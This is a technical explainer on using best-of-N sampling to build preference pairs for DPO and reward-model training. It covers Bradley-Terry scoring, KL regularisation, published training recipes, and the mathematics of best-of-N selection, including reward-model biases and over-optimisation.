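# Best-of-N sampling as a source of preference data: construction, compute cost and over-optimisation

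## Background: policies, reward models and preference pairs

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to the same prompt, a scoring function rates them, and only the highest-rated response is kept. The method can be used to produce preference data, which are pairs of a better and a worse response to the same prompt. For this use, a second model scores the responses, and a program pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Training on many such pairs makes the first model more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones, and the updated model can then write a new batch. Nobody has to read the responses, so the supply of pairs depends mostly on computing power and on how far the developer trusts the scores.

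A larger N takes more compute and finds higher-scoring responses. However, a high score does not guarantee a good response, and selecting strongly for score can make responses worse. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that the score of the selected answer keeps rising with N while accuracy peaks and then falls.

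### Policies and sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. This distribution is the policy, written π(y | x) for a prompt x and a response y. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given state. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action.

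A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. The model computes a raw score for each token, divides the scores by the temperature T, and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and at T = 1 they have probabilities of 75% and 25%, a ratio of 3 to 1. At T = 0.5 the ratio becomes 9 to 1, or 90% and 10%. At T = 2 it shrinks to about 1.7 to 1. As T approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, so five samples would be identical, with nothing to choose between. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says developers commonly use temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 when sampling several responses for training.

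### Reward models and why their scores are proxies

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score r(x, y). Developers usually build one from a language model by swapping its final layer for one that produces this number. The training data are comparisons: a person, or sometimes another model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices:

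P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. If y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one, training minimises −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), averaged over all comparisons. The loss is small when the chosen response scores clearly higher than the rejected one.

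The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons determine the gaps between scores for the same prompt, but not their absolute level.

Take the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" and five sampled responses, listed here by score. The scores are invented.

| Sample | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
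| A | As the Moon orbits, we see more or less of its sunlit half. | 2.1 |
| B | The same explanation, spread over four paragraphs | 1.4 |
| C | The Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon. (Wrong) | 0.9 |
| D | The correct explanation, opening with an expression of doubt | 0.3 |
| E | A list of Moon landings | −1.2 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge would prefer A to B about 67% of the time and A to E about 96% of the time. The order is sensible at both ends but wrong in the middle, where a confident incorrect answer ranks above a hesitant correct one.

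Real reward models make mistakes of this kind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Length also distorted the scores. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length so heavily that a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one.

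Reward models also have a substantial overall error rate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The best reward model listed averaged 84.1 across six domains, but scored only 66.3 on judging whether a response obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. That model is one of the five in which Fein and colleagues found biases.

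More data of the same kind would not necessarily fix this. Features such as length and confidence often go together with quality in the comparisons, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, no matter how many comparisons there are. A reward model that has learned to reward confidence instead of correctness can therefore still fit its training data well. Because its score is a proxy for quality, researchers who want to measure the gap between the two need a second, more trusted measure of quality. They call that measure the gold reward and the score being optimised the proxy reward.

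### Three uses of best-of-N

Applied to the five responses about the Moon, best-of-5 returns A. What happens to A next depends on the purpose.

The most familiar use of best-of-N is answering a user. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies this use, in which the user receives the selected response and the model stays unchanged. Each question requires sampling N new responses. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on each query.

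A developer can also fine-tune the model to reproduce the winners, leaving responses B to E unused. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. This method moves the extra computation to training, so the finished model needs only one sample per question.

To build a preference pair from best-of-N sampling, the program pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the others, which becomes the rejected response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes two common ways to choose the rejected response. The program can draw it at random from the other N − 1 or take the one with the lowest score. Taking the lowest is called max-min pairing, and in the example it gives A as chosen and E as rejected. With N = 2, both rules give the same pair, and the method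 reduces to an ordinary comparison of two responses.

Evidence about one use of best-of-N sampling does not automatically apply to another. Experiments on answering users measure the quality of the selected response, whereas experiments on training measure what the model writes after learning from thousands of selected responses. When the training data are preference pairs, the rejected responses also affect the result.

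### KL divergence and the regularised objective

Training on pairs moves the policy away from the base policy, the model from which training started, written π₀ below. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum over all responses y of π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", the base policy gives each 50%, and the trained policy says "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats. If the base policy had said "yes" only 1% of the time, the divergence would be about 3.8 nats. It therefore grows most when the trained policy starts to favour responses the base policy almost never wrote. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Swapping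 the two policies in the first example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, so the divergence is not symmetric.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a policy against a reward model, uses this quantity as a penalty. It looks for the policy π that maximises

(average of r(x, y) over prompts x and responses y sampled from π) − β · (average of KL(π ‖ π₀) over prompts)

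The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, weighted by the coefficient β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

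The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows with its score. In the yes-or-no case, suppose both answers start at 50% and "yes" scores one point more than "no". The best policy then gives "yes" a probability of 73% with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5 and over 99.99% with β = 0.1.

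Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues stress that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. Doubling the scores does not change which responses max-min pairing selects. In the Moon example, A still scores highest and E lowest.

### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning pursues the regularised objective by sampling from the policy throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs only a set of preference pairs. Their starting point is the formula for the best policy, rearranged to give the reward:

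r(x, y) = β log [ π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

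The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Their difference, multiplied by β, serves as the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. The function σ turns this gap into a probability that the chosen response wins, and −log makes the loss large when that probability is small.

For the Moon pair, y⁺ is A and y⁻ is E. At the first step the policy and the base policy are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The update raises the probability of A and lowers that of E. It is stronger the worse the policy currently orders the pair, so it weakens as the gap between A and E widens.

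Suppose that A has become twice as likely as at the start and E half as likely. With β = 1, the loss has dropped to 0.22. With β = 0.1, it has barely dropped, to 0.63. Reaching 0.22 would then take a relative shift between A and E of about a million to one, instead of four to one. Small changes per token can add up to a shift that large, since a hundred-token response becomes about a million times more likely if each token becomes about 15% more likely. Even so, a small β pushes the policy to move much further from where it started.

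β does not cap the distance either. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, observe that the KL constraint behind DPO holds only at the optimal solution and that nothing enforces it at intermediate training steps.

Standard DPO uses only part of the reward model's output. Responses B, C and D do not appear in the loss, so their probabilities change only as a side effect. The loss also ignores the size of the 3.3-point score gap between A and E. Training does not necessarily make A more likely and E less likely, because the loss depends on the difference between the two changes. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected response falling further. If the reward model had given its top score to C, the same loss would have trained the policy towards the error about the Earth's shadow.

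### Offline data, rounds and online data

DPO works on pairs from any source, so developers have to decide how often to replace them. In a fixed offline dataset, all the responses exist before training starts. They may come from the base policy or from other models, as in the preference data that Lambert describes for the open model Olmo 3. As training proceeds, the policy drifts away from the models that produced the data. Raheja and Pochhi explain that an offline method cannot discover good responses missing from the dataset, so those responses contribute nothing to the updates.

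Working in rounds is a compromise between training on a fixed dataset and fully online training, which samples new responses at every update. In each round, the developer samples responses from the current policy, scores and pairs them, and trains on the whole batch. The next round starts with the updated policy. The data are on-policy at the start of a round, meaning that they come from the model being trained, but are out of date by the end because the policy has changed.

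Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared these schedules by varying the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on everyday user requests, using max-min pairs scored by a reward model. They measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each response with one from a reference model. With GPT-4 as judge, the starting model's win rate was 27.3%. Offline DPO raised it to 53.2%, refreshing every ten updates raised it to 81.6%, and refreshing at every update raised it to 83.1%.

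Refreshing the data every ten updates therefore gave nearly all of the gain over offline data without fully online sampling. However, one pass through the prompts took about 32 updates, so this schedule renewed the data more often than training in full rounds would. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable on the same task, but it worked well on maths problems, where each pair matched a correct answer with an incorrect one and no reward model was used. Accuracy on the Math500 test was 53.7% with offline data, 58.9% with a refresh every 100 updates and 58.7% with fully online data.

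Fresh data did not remove the reward model's weaknesses. On the user requests, responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model giving longer responses higher scores. To account for this, they adjusted the scores for length when choosing which version of the trained model to keep.

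## How one round turns samples into preference pairs

Every step of a round, from choosing the prompts to training on the pairs, affects how much the policy can learn. A pair is useful if one response is clearly better than the other and the two differ little in other ways. Most of the choices developers make are meant to meet one of these two conditions.

LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese and English language models, is a recent, unusually well-documented example. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned each model on example answers. Each model then wrote four responses per prompt, a second language model scored them, and a program paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. This produced 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Each model trained on pairs of its own responses, so the data were on-policy when training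 began.

### Choosing the prompts

Most of the prompts for LLM-jp-4 came from a random sample of the datasets used in its earlier fine-tuning, which cover conversation, maths, coding and general knowledge. A set of safety-related requests was added. When a model does the scoring, almost any prompt will do, because nobody needs to know the right answer. A program that checks answers automatically needs prompts with known answers, such as the roughly 7,500 grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K training set, which *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used.

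The usual trouble at this step is a prompt that is too easy or too hard for the policy. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to pair. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p and the samples are independent. The chance that N samples include at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

If the policy solves a problem half the time, eight samples contain both a correct and an incorrect answer, which is enough for a usable pair, in 99% of cases. If it solves the problem 95% of the time, eight samples contain an incorrect answer in only 34% of cases, and 30 samples contain one in 79%. At a success rate of 99%, even 30 samples produce a usable pair only about a quarter of the time.

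The number of pairs can therefore shrink as the policy improves. Pang and colleagues also trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with 30 samples per question. The first round produced about 20,000 pairs, the second 11,000 and the third 5,000, because the improved model no longer gave any wrong answers to many of the questions.

Pang and colleagues added GSM8K's human-written solutions to the pool of correct responses, so that a problem the policy never solved could still give a pair. The chosen response in such a pair does not come from the policy, however. ARC has no written solutions, so its unsolved questions gave no pairs.

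### Sampling the responses

The developer now sets N and the temperature. LLM-jp-4 used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p restricts each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability.

At low temperatures, many of the samples are near-duplicates. Eight responses that make the same argument in slightly different words are little more useful than one, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores may reflect noise in the scorer more than quality. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, and some developers raise it from round to round. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues used 0.8 for the first two rounds and 1.3 for the next two, hoping to get enough wrong answers from a model that had become good at the task.

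Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, similarly raised the temperature over six rounds of maths training. They used 0.7 for three rounds, by which time accuracy had almost stopped rising, then 1.0 for two rounds and 1.2 for the last. They suspect the added variety explains why their model slightly outscored another team's DPO model. The other team trained on a different and much larger set of questions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of temperature.

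Raising the temperature also has a drawback. The DPO loss uses the policy's probabilities at temperature 1, and samples drawn at 1.3 come from a flatter distribution. They include mistakes the policy would rarely make in normal use, and training against such mistakes may improve it little.

### Where the score comes from

The scorer can be a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, an automatic check of the answer, or the policy itself.

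A reward model of the kind described earlier processes each response once and returns a decimal number. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, used the reward model ArmoRM to score eight samples per prompt while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions. *SimPO* (2024), which proposes an alternative to the DPO loss, reports significantly better results when a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, ranks the samples.

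Some reward models take two responses together and estimate the probability that the first is better. They can be more accurate than models that score one response at a time, but comparing every pair among 64 samples would take 2,016 comparisons. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) instead used a knockout-style tournament, which finds the approximate best and worst responses with far fewer comparisons.

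A judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written grading instructions, so it needs no training on human comparisons. The judge for LLM-jp-4 was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It rated helpfulness from 1 to 10, based on qualities such as correctness, relevance and depth, and rated responses to the safety prompts from 1 to 5. Instructions can also address a known bias, as these did by having the judge grade mainly the final answer and not penalise differences in the length of the reasoning before it.

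One problem with judges is that their whole-number ratings often tie. Licence terms can also rule out the strongest judges, and Liu, Kawahara and colleagues excluded OpenAI's proprietary GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models for this reason. gpt-oss-120b had also written most of the reasoning and answers in the earlier fine-tuning data, so LLM-jp-4 could have picked up its typical mistakes, which gpt-oss-120b is least likely to detect as a judge.

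For maths and similar tasks, a program can compare the final answer with the known one and give a score of 1 or 0. This removes the reward model and its biases, but the program checks only the answer. On a four-option question, a model that guesses 30 times will be right seven or eight times on average, and the reasoning behind those answers may be nonsense. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this noise in their ARC data. Accuracy on ARC still rose from 77.8% to 84.8% after one round, so the noise did not prevent learning. All correct responses also get the same score, whether the solution is clear or muddled.

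The policy itself can serve as a scorer once it has been through a round of DPO. The reward formula behind DPO, without the term that cancels between responses to the same prompt, gives each response a score:

implicit reward = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

In the earlier Moon example, response A became twice as likely and response E half as likely, so with β = 0.1 their implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.07. Computing them requires only the two models that DPO already uses. Tu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues as a promising use of this idea.

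Scoring with this formula has limits. Before any training, the policy and the base policy are identical and every response scores zero, so the first round needs another scorer. After that, the score reflects what the policy learned from its earlier pairs and adds no outside information, so a labelling mistake in the first round can be repeated in the second. Because the logarithm is a sum over tokens, long responses can also receive more extreme scores.

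Tu and colleagues compared several scorers in one round of maths training. They sampled eight responses per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 56.7% accuracy on four maths tests. Training on pairs of one random correct response and one random incorrect response raised the average to 63.0%. Max-min pairing gave 62.2% with a reward model that scored whole responses, and 62.8% with one that scored each reasoning step and used the lowest step score as the response's score.

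The best result, 64.0%, came from combining the step-by-step scores with the answer check. The program paired the highest-scoring correct response with additional rejected responses that scored highly but had the wrong answer. In the Moon example, this would pair A with C, the confident error about the Earth's shadow, as well as with E. The additional pairs are meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

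In this experiment, the choice of scorer changed the result by less than two points, and the choice of model mattered more. The same methods raised the average of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 25.4% to 26.5% at most. The scorers were also not independent, because known answers had helped to train the reward models. Accurate labels still matter. When Tu and colleagues reversed some preference labels at random, accuracy held up at low levels of noise but fell sharply at higher ones.

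### Making pairs and discarding the weak ones

With scores from a reward model or a judge, the usual rule is max-min pairing, which gives one pair per prompt. An automatic check only sorts responses into correct and incorrect, and any correct response can be paired with any incorrect one. Pang and colleagues made ten pairs per GSM8K problem by taking the next response from each group for each pair, returning to the start of a group when it ran out. With three correct and 27 incorrect responses, each correct response would appear in three or four pairs, and 17 incorrect ones would go unused. Using twenty pairs per problem instead of ten raised accuracy after one round only from 73.1% to 74.8%.

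Pairs with tied or nearly tied scores are the first to filter out. Decimal scores rarely tie exactly, but a very small gap is weak evidence of which response is better. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh kept a pair only if its ArmoRM scores differed by more than 0.01. This removed about 18% of the pairs, so they used 22% more prompts to compensate. The threshold is specific to ArmoRM's scale, so a developer using another reward model would have to choose a different threshold.

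When several responses shared the top rating, LLM-jp-4's program picked one at random as the chosen response. When several shared the lowest, it could use up to two as rejected responses. It then kept a helpfulness pair only if the top rating was above 6 and at least two points higher than the lowest. Ratings of 9, 9, 7 and 4 would therefore give a pair. Ratings of 9, 8, 8 and 8 would give nothing, because the gap is too small. Ratings of 6, 3, 2 and 2 would also give nothing, despite the four-point gap, because the top rating is not above 6. This minimum prevents the policy from learning to imitate a weak response just because it was the best of four.

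Discarding close calls may work better with machine labels than with human ones. Pace and colleagues found that they could train better reward models by removing the pairs their scoring model was least certain about. They contrast this with earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues, in which removing low-confidence human comparisons did harm. One explanation they offer is that a person's judgement of a close pair still carries information about human preferences, whereas a model's judgement is less reliable. Another is that human data are scarce, so filtering leaves too little to train on. Developers who can sample more responses do not face this shortage.

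Pairs need a separate filter for length, because if the chosen responses are usually longer than the rejected ones, the policy can reduce the loss simply by writing more. LLM-jp-4 dropped every pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. If the rejected response had 400 tokens, for example, the chosen one could have at most 600.

The length filter limits the difference within each pair, but chosen responses can still be consistently longer than rejected ones. If every chosen response were 1.4 times as long as its rejected partner, all the pairs would pass the filter and the data would still favour longer responses. The filter also discards pairs in which the better answer is longer for a good reason, such as when it gives a worked solution and the other gives only a guess.

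Filters can change the mix of prompts as well. LLM-jp-4 can reason briefly or at length before answering, and its developers built pairs at low, medium and high reasoning settings. From one collection of maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 5,000 pairs at each of the low and medium settings but only 874 at the high setting. This may be because longer reasoning brought more of the four answers up to the same rating. The limit of about 64,000 tokens per example may also have removed some of the longest responses.

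### Training on the pairs

The surviving pairs go into the DPO loss or a variant of it. LLM-jp-4 was trained on 256 pairs per update with two passes through the data, or about 1,200 updates for the smaller model. All of these updates used responses the model had written before the first one. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh used much shorter rounds. They took 1,024 prompts at a time, enough for 32 updates, and then sampled again from the new policy. They report that sampling at every update was slower and gave worse results, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues found it marginally better than sampling every ten updates. The best interval probably depends on the task and the training settings.

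The reference model in the loss can also change between rounds. Pang and colleagues used the previous round's model, and *Humanline* likewise reset the reference at the start of each round. The penalty for drifting then applies only to changes made in the current round, not to the total distance from the original model.

To stop the chosen response from becoming less likely during training, as often happens with DPO, Pang and colleagues added a term for each pair:

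− α · log π(y⁺ | x) / (number of tokens in y⁺)

This term is small when the policy gives the chosen response a high probability. After one round on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% with the term (α = 1) and to 61.8% without it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 17.7% with the term and was 12.4% with standard DPO.

The rejected responses were also necessary. When the same team fine-tuned the model on only the correct GSM8K solutions, accuracy reached just 65.2%. This training made the incorrect solutions more likely as well as the correct ones, presumably because the two are mostly similar.

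A change to the loss can partly replace the length filter. *SimPO* divides each response's log probability by its number of tokens, so the loss compares per-token averages instead of totals. It also drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed margin. LLM-jp-4 kept the standard totals and relied on its length filter.

The table compares four documented recipes. The row for Pang and colleagues describes their GSM8K experiment, and the row for Tu and colleagues describes the simplest version of their one-round comparison.

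| Recipe | Samples per prompt | Score | Pairing | What the recipe discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 | 4 | Judge, 1 to 10 (1 to 5 for safety) | Highest with lowest | Low top ratings, small gaps, length ratios above 1.5 |
| Humanline | 8 | ArmoRM reward model | Highest with lowest | Gaps of 0.01 or less |
| Pang and colleagues | 30 | Correct final answer | Ten correct-incorrect pairs per problem | Problems with no wrong answers, overlong responses |
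| Tu and colleagues | 8 | Correct final answer | One random correct-incorrect pair | Problems with only right or only wrong answers |

Many developers now use reinforcement learning for this stage of training, especially for reasoning, but LLM-jp-4 used none. Tu and colleagues tested whether DPO could match reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to 8,000 maths problems. Its average on five maths tests rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Two models that other teams trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, also on 8,000 problems, averaged 46.9% and 47.7%. These differences are too small to rank the methods, since one of the tests has only 30 questions. Tu and colleagues expect DPO to do worse than reinforcement learning in longer and larger training runs because it explores less.

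### Training the reward model on selected samples

The pairs can also be used to train the reward model instead of the policy. This use is older than DPO, and at first people supplied the labels. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, collected most of its reward model's training data from policies that imitated human demonstrations, with and without best-of-N selection. At answer time, people preferred the best of 64 responses to a single response from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. One explanation *WebGPT* offers is that the reward model had been trained on the kind of response that best-of-N selects, which may have made it harder for best-of-N to exploit.

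Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea on a larger scale at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to a 52-billion-parameter model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two responses. In a separate task designed to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues trained a first reward model on the initial dataset of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

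That reward model then selected the responses that the workers saw, most often from 16 samples. This second stage added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmfulness, but the extra sampling made the conversations noticeably slower. A third dataset of 22,000 helpfulness comparisons came from models trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated roughly every week for about five weeks as new comparisons arrived.

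The better responses filled a gap in the data. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. Such responses are harder to tell apart, and the first dataset contained few of them. Training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, so the reward model has to score them accurately.

In this scheme, the reward model selects the responses and people choose the better one. If the model selects a confident but false response, a worker can still vote against it, and that vote becomes training data that corrects the error. In max-min pairing, the same score selects and labels the responses, so nothing in the round can reveal the mistake. Human labels were far from perfect, though, because the workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that did not work. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers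 on only about 63% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues handled close comparisons by asking how strong each preference was and leaving out the weakest.

Pace and colleagues removed people from the second stage. Their method, West-of-N (from "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N"), uses a reward model trained on human comparisons to pick the best and worst of 64 samples for each new prompt. These two responses form a synthetic preference pair, and a second reward model is trained on a mixture of human and synthetic pairs. They tested several versions on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on unseen human comparisons and how often the response it picked from 64 samples beat an ordinary response, according to a separately trained judge.

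| Synthetic pairs added to the human data | Accuracy | Win rate of selected response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two samples, labelled by the first reward model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best sample with a random other | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best sample with the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With only two samples, the first reward model has to label every pair, including pairs it cannot reliably rank, and its mistakes make the second model slightly worse. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a large group avoids most such pairs. The gain was similar to or larger than that from adding the same number of human comparisons. Pace and colleagues attribute this partly to the source of the responses, because the human comparisons often involved text the policy was unlikely to generate.

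They also give a mathematical argument for the method. Let P be the reward model's probability that one response is better than another, and P\* the true probability. Assume that the two differ by at most ε for any pair of responses. With unlimited samples, the selected pair has the highest P of all pairs. Its true probability is therefore at most 2ε below that of any other pair, where one ε covers the error on the selected pair and the other covers the error on the pair it is compared with. If some pair has a true probability close to 1, the label on the selected pair is correct with a probability of at least about 1 − 2ε, which is 80% when ε is 0.1.

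The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that the error is small for every pair. A single response that the reward model scores far too high can make ε so large that the guarantee is worthless, and sampling more responses makes such a response more likely to appear and be selected. Pace and colleagues raise this risk but saw no sign of it up to N = 64, where GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often than at smaller N. They found that the selected responses became less likely under the policy as N grew. Removing the least likely pairs gave them a reward model that was better at picking a good response from the policy's own samples.

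## What selecting the best of N does to the distribution of responses

Best-of-N sampling is equivalent to drawing one response from a new distribution, whose exact form can be derived with elementary probability. The same distribution applies to an answer shown to a user and to the chosen response in a preference pair, because both are selected the same way. A policy trained on such pairs only approximates this distribution, and how closely depends on the training loss.

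### The rank of the selected response

Scores are hard to compare across prompts and reward models, so the calculation uses ranks. The reward quantile of a response y, written u(y), is the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of those responses. Assume for now that no two responses have the same score and that each response is very rare. The quantile of one random response from the base policy is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

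The best of N samples has a quantile below t only if all N samples do. The samples are independent, so this happens with probability t^N. Differentiating gives the density of the selected response's quantile, N · u^(N−1). For a single base response the density is 1 everywhere, so best-of-N defines a new policy that multiplies each base probability by this factor:

π_N(y | x) = N · u(y)^(N−1) · π₀(y | x)

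With N = 5, a response at the top of the ranking becomes five times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about a third as likely. The probability is unchanged at u = 0.67, so roughly the top third of responses become more likely and the rest become less likely. No response can become more than N times as likely, and a response with zero probability under the base policy still has zero probability after selection. The formula depends only on ranks, so rescaling the scores leaves π_N unchanged.

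A judge that uses the same scores would prefer a response with quantile u to a fresh base response with probability u. The win rate of best-of-N against the base policy is therefore the average quantile of the selected response:

win rate = ∫₀¹ u · N u^(N−1) du = N / (N + 1)

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an argument that needs no calculus. If we draw N + 1 responses and assign N of them to best-of-N and one to the base policy, each response is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N has the highest-scoring response with probability N/(N + 1).

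By symmetry, the lowest-scoring sample has an average quantile of 1/(N + 1). Max-min pairing therefore matches responses from around the 80th and 20th percentiles when N = 4, and from around the 98th and 2nd when N = 64.

These win rates hold only if the score is correct, and other judges only partly agree with it. For N = 64, the formula gives 98.5%, compared with 68% from human judges in *WebGPT* and 85% to 90% from the separate judge in Pace and colleagues' tests.

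### The distance from the base policy

The factor N u^(N−1) is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The KL divergence from the base policy is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses:

KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) · log( N u^(N−1) ) du

= log N + (N − 1) · ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) · log u du

= log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N for the selected response.

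OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers an intuition for this result. Taking the best of N is roughly like sampling from the top 1/N of responses, and a policy that sampled only from there would have a KL of exactly log N. For large N, best-of-N selects a response in the top 1/N only about 63% of the time, and its KL is almost one nat lower.

The table gives both quantities for several values of N. The last two columns are in standard deviations, calculated on the assumption that the base policy's scores follow a normal distribution.

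| N | Win rate | KL (nats) | Best score, above the mean | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 | 3.53 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 | 2.83 | 5.65 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 | 6.48 |

Quadrupling N adds at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the KL divergence from the base policy, so best-of-N cannot move far from that policy with a reasonable amount of compute. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

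### How much the score rises

The win rate and KL formulas hold for any reward model without ties, but how much the score rises depends on the spread of the base policy's scores. For a normal distribution, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the exact average of the highest of N draws, which is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for N = 5 and 2.75 for N = 200. The lowest draw is equally far below the mean, so the average gap between best and worst is 2.33 standard deviations for N = 5 and 5.49 for N = 200.

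Returns diminish quickly as N grows. Taking the best of five samples raises the expected score by 1.16 standard deviations over a single sample. Going from 5 to 25 adds 0.80, and going from 25 to 125 adds 0.62. For very large N, the expected maximum grows like √(2 log N). This expression is an upper bound that is loose at practical sizes, giving 1.79 for N = 5 and 3.26 for N = 200.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a tighter bound that applies to every policy, however a developer produced it. Suppose that the base policy's scores have a standard deviation of σ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Then

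average score of π − average score of π₀ ≤ σ · √( 2 · KL(π ‖ π₀) )

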